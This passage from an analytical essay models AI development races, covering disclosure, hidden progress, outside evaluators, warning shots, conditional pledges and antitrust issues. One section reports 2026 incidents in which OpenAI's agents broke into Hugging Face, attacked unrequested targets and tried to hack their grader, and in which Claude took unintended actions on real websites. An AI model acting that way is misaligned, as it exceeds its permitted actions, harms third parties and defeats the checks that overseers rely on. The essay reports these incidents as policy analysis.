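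When μ is 1.44 and we average over all possible leads, openness is safer at m = 4, with a 31% chance of disaster compared with 36% for private knowledge. At m = 7, openness is more dangerous, with a 47% chance compared with 45%. The ranking changes at about m = 6.

There is no simple formula for the switch at a finite m. When any lead is decisive and μ is at least 1 + e, openness is more dangerous than private knowledge if

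μ > [(1 + e)² + e²]/(3e)

At e = 0.5, this means that μ has to be above 1.67. (The draft prints a cube in place of the first square, but Armstrong and colleagues' formulas give a square.)

The peer-reviewed version, *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races* (2023), also concludes that public information is less risky than private information unless the race is highly decisive. Both versions find that a race is more dangerous when the loser's precautions matter more. Overall safety in the model is a weighted average of the two teams' precautions, so giving the loser more weight makes the winner less responsible for the result. This assumption explains the apparent conflict with the earlier finding that a dangerous second system can make developers hold back.

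It is unclear whether AI is a highly decisive race. Emery and colleagues expect high decisiveness if developers can reach transformative AI by adding computing power to known methods, and low decisiveness if they still have to search among many possible approaches. The commercial race looks fairly indecisive, since OpenAI matched Anthropic's best model within eight days. That could change if a company's AI sped up the company's research enough to turn a lead of weeks into one of years.

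The draft also assumes that someone else decides what the teams know. If developers could choose what to disclose, a leader might announce its position only when it was far ahead. Its rivals would soon take silence as a sign that the race was close, which would alarm them as much as knowing the facts. A policy of calming disclosures therefore works only if a developer commits to it before it knows what it will have to disclose.

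### Hidden progress

So far, we have assumed that each team chooses its precautions only once. If developers can respond to each other over time, secrecy has another drawback, because it lets a developer break an agreement before anyone notices.

*Cooperating against Catastrophe*, by Fudenberg and Koh, models firms that can keep pace with safety research. In one version, rivals see a firm's progress only when it deploys, after a lag L. A firm that secretly switches from the agreed speed g to full speed builds a lead of L(1 − g) before its rival can react. With g = 0.5 and a lag of one year, that lead is six months of full-speed progress. The rival can then start racing too, but the first firm keeps its lead and the extra profit until disaster strikes.

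Fudenberg and Koh find that the lag matters only when the hazard is intermediate. If the hazard is too low, firms can't sustain pacing in equilibrium even with a very short lag. If the hazard is high enough, they can sustain it however long the lag is. In between, they can sustain it only up to a maximum lag. The next table shows this maximum for the made-up firms from earlier, with g = 0.5 and a discount rate of 15%.

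| Yearly hazard | Longest lag that allows pacing |
|---|---|
| Below 0.05 | None |
| 0.051 | 5 months |
| 0.055 | 2.2 years |
| 0.07 | 15 years |
| Above 0.075 | Any |

Firms that believe the danger is greater can therefore tolerate more secrecy, though slow safety research reduces that tolerance. At a hazard of 0.10, firms could sustain pacing with any lag if safety research were faster (g = 0.5), but only with a lag of five years or less if it were slower (g = 0.2).

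These limits are long because the firms' profits grow by only about 10% a year when both race. If profit growth, the hazard and the discount rate were all ten times as high, the limits would be a tenth as long. The 5 months in the second row would shrink to about two weeks, and the 2.2 years in the third to less than three months. Hidden progress would then be a serious obstacle for companies that test models internally for months.

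Fudenberg and Koh suggest that firms could shorten the lag by letting an outside evaluator, such as METR, follow their internal research. The firms themselves would benefit, since each could show that it was not cheating.

### Learning that a rival has stopped

In Fudenberg and Koh's *Racing to Ruin*, a firm learns only after a random delay that its rival has permanently stopped. Until then, the firm that stopped first falls behind while the other continues, so the danger remains.

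In one of the paper's examples, racing until disaster becomes an equilibrium when the average delay is above 15 years, taking a year as the unit of time. The longest tolerable delay is

(λ − α + β)/(rα)

where λ is the hazard, α and β are the effects of a firm's own and its rival's progress on profit, and r is the discount rate. A greater hazard again makes firms more tolerant of slow news.

Faster news can do harm if the firms also distrust each other. Suppose each firm thinks there is only about an 8% chance that its rival is rational, and that otherwise the rival will never stop. The same example then gives three outcomes:

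- If news takes more than 2.3 years on average, rational firms can agree to stop together, though they may also race.
- If it takes between 7 months and 2.3 years, they always race.
- If it takes less than 7 months, stopping first can be worthwhile, because a rational rival will soon follow.

In the middle range, news travels fast enough that each firm prefers to keep going until it has confirmed that its rival has stopped, so neither stops. Fudenberg and Koh therefore describe transparency as double-edged.

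This is a weak argument against monitoring. In the example, faster news destroys an agreement only if each firm thinks the chance that its rival is rational is between about 7% and 12%. If each firm puts that chance at 50%, faster news only helps. Still, rivals who trust each other very little may be better off with rapid monitoring or a common stopping date than with reports that arrive a year late.

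### Publishing the findings themselves

Gan considers a much more radical form of openness, in which every lab immediately publishes all its capability findings. In Gan's main model, this would slow the three labs to the pace of the common rule and cut the chance of catastrophe from 75% to 5.8%.

It does this by giving all the labs a shared frontier. No lab can get ahead of the others, so going faster no longer improves a lab's chance of winning the prize. If the contest disappeared but the labs kept separate frontiers, the chance of catastrophe would still be 12%, because each lab would take into account only a third of the hazard that its speed added.

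A shared frontier also removes that problem. When one of three labs does more research, it now brings forward everyone's finish date, but only by a third as much as if all three did more. Its benefit from finishing sooner falls to a third, which matches the share of the hazard it takes into account. It therefore weighs speed against danger in the same proportion as the whole industry would.

Gan gives three reasons why publication would achieve less in practice. Labs could publish late, and in the model a six-month head start multiplies a lab's odds against a rival by about 1.6. They could also keep some research private and compete on that instead. Foreign rivals could use the findings without publishing their own.

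The result also depends on every lab taking part. A lab that published alone would lose its advantage and help its rivals go faster, without giving them any reason to slow down. It would also help anyone else who wanted to build a dangerous system, a risk the model leaves out.

### What METR could and could not publish

In 2026, Anthropic chose a middle course between secrecy and publication by giving METR staff access to internal data. The equivalent of about two and a half full-time METR staff worked at the company from 12 August to 29 October. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), they held about 15 interviews and studied data on test results, computing power, staff numbers and the use of AI. METR took no payment, but Anthropic let it use its models for free for the work.

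The evaluators concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. Using Anthropic's version of a broad capability index, they estimated the pace at 1.9 times its earlier level, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. They guessed that AI caused about 80% of the acceleration. When they included models from all developers, the estimated pace fell to 1.4 times its earlier level.

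METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) reports that Anthropic redacted a majority of the evidence the evaluators found most informative, so readers cannot check most of the reasoning. Anthropic said it was removing confidential details that could help its competitors advance faster. METR could still publish its main conclusions about risk, disclose that Anthropic had made redactions, and tell readers whether its findings depended on the redacted material.

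Anthropic's reason for the redactions is plausible, because detailed evidence of how AI speeds up research could help a rival do the same. Gan's argument for openness does not apply here, since other companies had not agreed to publish similar evidence. But the redactions also protect Anthropic's commercial lead, and outsiders cannot tell how much each motive mattered. Even the evidence METR saw had several plausible interpretations.

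The published estimate could encourage racing. It appeared in the same month that Anthropic and OpenAI released models of almost equal ability, so OpenAI could take it as a warning that Anthropic was about to pull ahead. News like this makes disclosure dangerous in a decisive race. But a rival that trusts METR no longer has to guess how fast Anthropic is moving, and might otherwise have guessed a faster pace.

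The assessment also corrected Anthropic's own account. In August, Anthropic said publicly that AI was speeding up its research, "but not yet by a factor of 2". *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that in the private version of the same document, Anthropic called it plausible that the true figure was above 2. From the private figures, METR calculated that one leading indicator implied an acceleration by a factor of 1.97. It suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative than "less than two".

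An evaluator with this much access could become too close to the company, but METR has publicly disagreed with Anthropic. In May, METR (2026) wrote that an earlier risk report did not adequately support its conclusion. In March, METR (2026) reviewed the unredacted version of a report on the risk of sabotage by Claude Opus 4.6 and commented on Anthropic's redactions.

However, the arrangement has large gaps as a way to enforce pacing. It covered one company, which had volunteered. A rival relying on the November publication would have learned about mid-August progress 12 weeks late. To pace each other, firms would need evaluators in every company at once, reporting continuously.

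### What to reveal, and to whom

A developer can use the following rule of thumb.

| Information | Who should have it |
|---|---|
| Whether the developer is keeping to an agreed pace | Rivals and the public, as soon as possible |
| Its approximate level of capability | The public, unless rivals are nearly level and a small lead could decide the race |
| Its exact internal progress | A confidential verifier with the same access to every competitor |
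| Methods that would help others advance | Only the verifier, unless all serious competitors publish at once |

A confidential verifier is better than publication when publishing the evidence would speed up rivals or show them that they are nearly tied. Suppose two companies have agreed not to exceed a certain level of capability. The verifier could announce each week that both were below the limit, without revealing that one was only a few days behind the other. Each company would then know that the other was not cheating.

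The verifier must be free to announce a violation, contradict the company and disclose that important evidence is missing. Its funding should not depend on the companies it inspects. Rivals must also believe the verifier, which may be difficult across borders. A Chinese developer has little reason to trust an American evaluator that has had access only to American companies, so an agreement between the two countries would probably need joint inspection teams.

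Publication is better when outsiders have to make their own decision. A legislature considering limits on AI research needs to know how fast the research is accelerating, even if it doesn't need to know how the companies accelerated it.

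## Decide whether to disclose dangers, safety methods and conditions for stopping

A developer that finds a serious fault in its system, or a way to fix one, has to decide whether to tell its rivals. The news could make them more careful, but it could also give them a reason to hurry. A developer can also tell its rivals what would make it stop.

### Warning rivals about a danger

Evidence of misalignment mainly changes p, the chance that a deployment causes a catastrophe. In the build-or-pause game with W and L at 1 and D at 9, a joint pause is stable only when p is above 10%. Evidence that raises both players' estimates of p from 8% to 15% therefore makes a joint pause possible, but a rise from 5% to 8% does not.

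Suppose A and B both estimate p at 8%, and A's private tests then show that p is 15%. If A tells nobody, B will still build. A should then build too, because it expects to lose 1.35 if it builds and 2.2 if it pauses.

A could warn B privately, but B may suspect A of exaggerating. At 15%, A should pause only if it is at least 63% sure that B will too, so it must be fairly sure that B believed the warning.

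A published incident is more credible, because few developers would invent an accident that embarrasses them. Each developer also knows that its rivals have read about it. But developers may still disagree about what the incident means. One may conclude that p is 15% for everybody, while another may conclude that A is careless.

A joint finding leaves less room for that disagreement. If evaluators whom both developers trust tested both systems and published one estimate, each developer would know p and that its rival had seen the same number. Joint testing would take longer than issuing a press release. The evaluators might also find that p was only 5%, which would remove the developers' reason to pause.

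Amodei welcomes steps by the White House to set up a hotline with China for reporting AI incidents. These reports will be more like private warnings than joint findings unless each government lets the other examine the evidence.

Developers also choose which dangers to publish. *Dario Amodei Wants Two More Years to Understand His Models* (Ball, 2026) quotes Amodei's admission that although Anthropic's safety documents run to hundreds of pages, "we are still the ones choosing what to include and omit". An honest developer may lose customers to a secretive one with the same faults. Requiring every developer to report serious incidents would reduce that disadvantage.

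### When the warning is about one developer

After an incident in one company's system, its rivals may conclude that they are safer, which raises g rather than their own p. The table uses Tan's model with D set to 20, an entry cost of 1 and no payoff for second place. B's system has caused an incident, and A has to decide what the incident means.

| What A concludes | A's own p | B's p, as A sees it | Smallest prize for which A preempts |
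|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing new | 10% | 10% | 1.11 |
| All such systems are more dangerous | 20% | 20% | 1.25 |
| Only B's system is more dangerous | 10% | 20% | None needed |

The same incident can therefore make A slightly more patient or remove its reason to wait. If B wants to encourage restraint, it should publish both the incident and the test that exposes the fault, so that A can check its own system.

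### Do smaller disasters slow a race?

A "warning shot" is a disaster that people survive and might learn from. Tan's examples are a trading agent that crashes financial markets and a system that cuts off power to hospitals to balance the electricity grid. Tan predicts that such an event won't bring about the global cooperation that some people expect from a kind of Chernobyl for AI, because it would mainly raise estimates of D, and D cancels out for a player that is sure its rival will deploy.

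A warning shot could even speed up the race if each player thinks it is the safer one. In Tan's model, when D is 20 and the perceived gap is 2 percentage points, a prize of 0.67 is enough to make a player preempt. If a disaster convinces the player that D is 40, a prize of 0.22 is enough. Tan makes an exception for a disaster bad enough to make governments impose liability or prize-sharing.

A warning shot could also change two other beliefs that this argument leaves out. It could raise everyone's estimate of p, though the table shows that this would have little effect on a player that is sure its rival will deploy. It could also raise q, the chance that the rival will hold back, because each developer can see that the others are alarmed. Once q is above zero, D no longer cancels completely.

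The break-ins of 2026 provide a mild test. In July, OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, attacking targets nobody had asked them to attack and trying to hack the program grading them. According to Ball, Amodei changed his mind about slowing down because of this incident and because AI systems across the industry had started to help build their successors.

Developers made some sacrifices afterwards. OpenAI scrapped GPT-6.1 Astra in September. Berkowitz (2026) reports in *AI's most powerful CEOs hit the brakes* that Altman said the same month that OpenAI would not go public in 2026 because it had too much safety work to do. In October, Anthropic announced in *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* that Claude had taken unintended actions on real websites, and suspended live internet access for all its internal evaluations.

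But the race did not visibly slow. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google all released new models within about ten days in November. METR estimated that Anthropic was improving its models about twice as fast as before, and the period it measured includes the months just after the Hugging Face break-in.

So far, this fits Tan's prediction better than the hope that a warning shot would stop the race, but the evidence is weak. The break-ins were far less serious than Tan's examples, coming second in the commercial race still pays well, and nobody knows how fast the companies would have gone without the incidents. Tan's exception is also untested, because the break-ins have not yet led to new federal liability or prize-sharing.

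### Sharing safety methods

A developer that shares a safety method can lower its rivals' p, what they give up for safety (k), or both. If the developer was ahead on safety, sharing also narrows the gap (g).

In Tan's model, sharing a safety method gives the safer developer less reason to hurry and its rival more. In the earlier example, where both agreed that A's p was 10% and B's was 20%, A preempted even without a prize, while B did so only for a prize above 3.75. If A shares a method that cuts B's p to 12%, A needs a prize of at least 0.67, but B now needs only 1.59. On balance this is an improvement, because neither developer deploys until the prize reaches 0.67, and B's system is less dangerous if B does deploy first.

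Rivals may also respond to a better safety method by taking more risk elsewhere. In Gan's model, they do this by speeding up, which cancels 26–34% of the safety improvement, so sharing the method still reduces the danger. The exception, discussed earlier, is a race in which developers have been holding back and the new method makes a powerful system just safe enough to tempt them to go ahead.

Some safety methods also make systems more capable. Training language models on human ratings began partly as alignment research, and it later helped make chatbots popular. Before publishing a method, a developer should ask whether it would help a rival make its system safer or mainly help the rival finish that system sooner.

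Amodei describes sharing as part of a "Race to the Top", in which companies compete to be responsible. Anthropic publishes its methods and also uses competition for staff to spread its practices. Amodei asks new recruits to tell the companies they turned down which of Anthropic's practices attracted them. He says that after a few recruits do this, those companies almost always become much more interested in the practice. If he is right, some precautions help a company hire, so they put it at less of a disadvantage than they appear to.

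He admits that this strategy works best for the leading company, and that being ahead also speeds up the field. But a developer can publish a useful method without being in the lead, so the strategy supports sharing more than it supports racing.

### Trading knowledge for restraint

A leader could also share its knowledge only with rivals that agree to stop. *The IAEA Solution* (Stafford and Trager, 2022), a preliminary draft, models such an agreement between two states.

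Both states start with some knowledge of AI, and one is ahead. In each period, a state can pay for research, which may produce a discovery but may also cause an accident that harms both states. Any discovery that goes beyond the leader's knowledge may be transformative AI, which ends the race. The winner gains from it in every later period, while the loser is harmed. Until then, a state gets the full benefit of a discovery that only it has, and the two states split the benefit of any discovery they share.

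Under the agreement, the laggard stops its research. Whenever the leader makes a discovery, it gives the laggard an older one, so the gap between them stays the same. If either side breaks the agreement, both race from then on. The laggard gets new technology without paying for research, and the leader is certain to reach transformative AI first. Both suffer fewer accidents because only one of them is experimenting.

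The agreement may work only if the gap is neither too small nor too large. In one of Stafford and Trager's examples, the leader must be exactly two discoveries ahead. When the gap is one, the laggard would rather try to overtake. When it is three or more, the leader is so likely to win that it would rather keep its discoveries to itself.

Higher stakes can make the agreement easier to reach. If the harm from losing the race falls from 4 to 1 in the same example, the laggard would accept the agreement at any gap, but the leader would never share because it would have too little to fear from losing.

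Paying the laggard to stop is often less reliable than sharing knowledge with it. A laggard that receives a single payment can take the money and carry on. If the payments are regular, the leader pulls further ahead until the laggard can no longer threaten to catch up, and then the leader has no reason to keep paying. The laggard can foresee this, so it may refuse the deal. Sharing knowledge avoids this problem because it keeps the laggard close enough to resume the race.

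Stafford and Trager find that the agreement can work even if the leader cannot see whether the laggard is doing secret research. This is possible when transformative AI is probably far off, or when accidents are likely or severe. A leader that expects more accidents is also more willing to share with a distant laggard, to prevent the accidents that the laggard's own research would cause. Believing that the technology is dangerous can therefore help here too. But in this model the danger comes from the research leading up to transformative AI, and the final system always benefits the winner. The model therefore can't show what states would do if they feared the final system most.

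Stafford and Trager's historical example is the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty. The United States and the Soviet Union originally wanted a treaty that only stopped the spread of nuclear weapons. Countries without the bomb, including several that could have built one within a decade, refused to forgo it without getting something in return. The final version, which the UN General Assembly approved in June 1968, promised them help with civilian nuclear technology. Stafford and Trager count nine states with nuclear weapons and about 40 that could develop them.

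It is hard to tell how much of this restraint the exchange explains. Some countries also relied on a nuclear-armed ally for protection, and there is evidence that civilian nuclear assistance made states more likely to seek weapons. The risk from sharing could be worse for AI, because the knowledge that makes a product useful may also bring a laggard close to building the dangerous system.

Anthropic and OpenAI are probably too evenly matched for this kind of deal, since neither would accept permanent second place if it were only days behind. Such a deal is more plausible between a country with a clear lead and one that could still catch up.

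### "We will stop if they do"

A conditional promise is meant to change q, but whether it can depends on the game. In the first payoff table at the start, where the shared danger reduces payoffs by 1, a developer whose rival has stopped gains 1 by breaking its promise if the game is played only once. In the second table, where the danger reduces payoffs by 3, the developer would lose 1 by breaking its promise, so it has a reason to keep it once it is sure that its rival has stopped.

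Even then, two developers could both say "We will stop if they do" and carry on racing without either breaking its promise. They also need to agree on a date or an event at which both will stop.

Verification can make A confident enough in B to stop. Suppose A thinks B is equally likely to stop or to continue in secret, and an inspector then reports that B has stopped. If the inspector misses half of all secret projects, the report raises A's confidence that B has stopped to two-thirds, which is just enough for A to stop when the loss from the danger is 3. If A had given B only a 20% chance of stopping, the inspector would have to catch seven out of eight secret projects to give A the same confidence.

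If the loss from the danger is only 1, even a perfect inspector is not enough, because A gains by racing when it is certain that B has stopped. A must also face a penalty if caught. If the inspector catches half of all cheats, the penalty must be above 2 to outweigh the gain of 1. In a race that lasts for years, the penalty could be that B resumes racing.

Developers could also reduce the trust they need by stopping in stages. When the harm from the danger is 3, a developer that stops alone gets 1, which is 2 less than it would have got by racing. If both sides slowed down in ten equal steps and checked each one, a betrayed developer would lose only about 0.2.

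Inspectors checking whether a company has stopped training need to see more than its public releases, because it can cancel a product and keep training the successor. *Anthropic grants outside evaluators permanent access to the company* (Nolan, 2026) reports that in September Anthropic gave outside evaluators permanent access to its safety practices. This access could let Anthropic prove that it had stopped training, but not find out whether OpenAI had.

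### OpenAI's promise to help a rival

In its 2018 charter, OpenAI promised to stop competing with another "value-aligned, safety-conscious project" and start assisting it if that project came close to building AGI first. OpenAI said a typical trigger might be "a better-than-even chance of success in the next two years".

If the leading developer believed this promise, it could take more time over safety without worrying that OpenAI would overtake it. The promise would also remove one competitor at the most dangerous stage of the race. It could be in OpenAI's interest too, if OpenAI expected to lose little when a careful rival won.

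OpenAI has promised to help a sufficiently careful rival, but it decides which rivals qualify, and a company that considers itself the safest will rarely decide that one does. The promise also depends on one project being clearly ahead. If Anthropic made the same promise while the two companies were level, each might have to help the other, or each might claim to be the one that deserved help. The promise would be more credible if it specified a test for how close a rival must be to building AGI and let an outside body decide when a rival had passed it.

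### The calls to slow down in 2026

In July 2026, 1,171 employees of leading AI companies signed *Pacing the Frontier*, a statement about AI that automates AI research. They warned that companies and countries were under intense pressure not to slow down unilaterally, and asked the American government to support an international effort to develop tools for pacing this research. Leo Gao of OpenAI added in a personal comment that nobody was willing to stop alone.

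John Schulman, the chief scientist of Thinking Machines, signed the statement because it helped establish common knowledge that coordination might be necessary. The other signatories included the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta AI, so senior researchers at rival companies now know that they share this concern. But the signatories asked only for the ability to slow down, and their signatures did not commit their employers to anything.

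Amodei went further on 12 September with an essay that proposed three steps. Companies would give embedded evaluators access similar to an employee's. Democratic governments would work with the industry to control the pace of AI. The United States would seek to coordinate with China on safety while keeping its restrictions on AI technology exports. Berkowitz reports that Musk, Altman and Hassabis all endorsed the essay within nine hours.

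These replies probably raised q a little, since each company learned that the heads of the others would publicly support a slowdown. But Hassabis said that the details still needed work, and the endorsements Berkowitz quotes contain no date or limit. Amodei said that democracies could slow down only by as much as their lead over China, because otherwise Chinese projects would pull ahead. Berkowitz saw no sign of a similar change of mind in China.

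In November, Amodei proposed laws based on five principles: risk assessments, testing and auditing, evaluators inside companies, a speed limit on AI that improves itself, and pacing the frontier. The speed limit would make a company wait, perhaps for 60 to 90 days, before using a much stronger model to help build the next one. Parekh reports that Anthropic already has a 14-day version. The difference suggests that Anthropic is willing to wait much longer if its rivals have to wait too. One would expect this in a stag hunt, but a company in a prisoner's dilemma would also prefer a rule that bound everyone.

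Amodei still rejects a complete pause as infeasible and undesirable. Terry (2026), in *Dario Amodei Again Urges Congress to Regulate AI*, reports that even his more limited proposals had a "chilly reception" outside Anthropic.

A purely voluntary slowdown could last in some models but not in others. In Gan's model, a pledge to slow to the common rule's pace would collapse because each lab would gain by speeding up again. But Gan's labs choose one research share for the whole takeoff, so they cannot respond when a rival cheats. The firms in Fudenberg and Koh's model can respond, so they can keep to a safe pace without a law if the hazard is high enough and they notice cheating soon enough. The November releases show that companies were still competing, but not whether they were already going more slowly than they could have.

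### The Accord and the antitrust dispute

Six companies signed the White House Accord of 29 September: the chipmaker Nvidia and the AI developers Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI and xAI. According to Gan, each company will monitor its models' capabilities and alignment, have an internal team check that these controls work, hire an outside auditor or evaluator, and set up an independent board committee to oversee the results.

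The Accord is voluntary, doesn't limit the companies' speed, sets no penalties, and doesn't require them to publish the audits. A private audit may lower p by exposing faults, but it does little for q because rivals can't see the findings. The Accord could still help with joint findings, since the companies agreed to meet regularly to set safety standards.

Such meetings carry a legal risk, because competition law restricts agreements between rivals. The Associated Press reported in *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement on AI slowdown* that chatbot subscribers sued Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and SpaceXAI (Musk's AI company) on 18 September. The subscribers alleged that the company leaders' public support for slowing AI down amounted to an illegal agreement. Amodei had asked the government for a narrow exemption for safety talks, while Altman had said that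 safety work did not need to wait for one.

The subscribers' concern is reasonable in principle, because companies that agreed to delay better models could face less pressure to cut the prices of their existing ones. But developers may be in a stag hunt, where each would stop if it expected the others to. If the law banned every such agreement, they would have no safe way to tell each other that they were willing to stop.

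Gan suggests treating agreements on safety standards and the pace of research differently from agreements on prices or output. American guidance already calls for weighing the benefits of some joint ventures and standard-setting against their harm to competition. Gan does not claim that exempting safety agreements from antitrust law would be harmless. A law that set the pace for everyone would largely avoid the antitrust problem, because companies would not have to make an agreement with each other.

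### Do such calls protect incumbents?

Critics suspect that the leading companies want rules that would protect their position. David Sacks, a former Trump administration official, challenged OpenAI and Anthropic to slow down without waiting for the government. If they didn't, he wrote, "we'll know this was just another bid for regulatory capture". Fudenberg and Koh also cite critics who warn that government intervention could mainly protect established firms and their profits.

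There is a good economic argument for this suspicion. Gan points out that if every lab slows down equally, their order of arrival does not change, so the leader keeps its lead. Audits and resident evaluators also cost a small company a larger share of its budget. The leaders may also have been trying to avoid a crackdown on terms they didn't choose, and Berkowitz suggests that publicly putting safety first may have been the industry's only way to do so.

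However, Sacks's dare is a poor test of sincerity. In a stag hunt, a developer that sincerely fears a catastrophe would still refuse to stop alone if it expected its rivals to continue. A rule can also be useful even if the company proposing it has selfish motives.

The details of a proposal are more informative. A rule designed to protect the public could exempt small developers far from the frontier and put its strictest limits on whoever is ahead. A company that wanted to answer Sacks could publish a conditional pledge that said what work it would stop, when it would stop, which rivals had to join and who would inspect them all. Its rivals could then publicly accept or refuse.

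### Choosing what to disclose

| Disclosure | Belief it mainly changes | Likely effect | Condition |
|---|---|---|---|
| Private warning | The rival's estimate of p | Little change | The rival believes it, and the sender knows this |
| Published incident | p for all systems, or g if people blame one developer | Restraint in the first case, haste in the second | Rivals can test their own systems for the same fault |
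| Joint finding | p and q | A joint pause becomes easier | All sides trust the evaluators, and p is above the level at which restraint is stable |
| Evidence that a catastrophe would be worse | D | Restraint, or haste by developers that think they are safer | Rivals might wait, and nobody claims a large safety advantage |
| Published safety method | k, p and g | Safer systems, partly offset by faster deployment | The method adds little capability |
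| Knowledge in exchange for restraint | What the laggard expects from coming second | The laggard stops its own research | The gap is neither too small nor too large |
| General call to slow down | q, slightly | Little change without further action | Costly action follows |
| "We will stop if they do" | q | A joint pause in a stag hunt | A shared trigger and inspection, plus penalties in a prisoner's dilemma |
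| Promise to help a safe leader | The leader's fear that others will overtake it | The leader can take more time | An outside body decides who qualifies |
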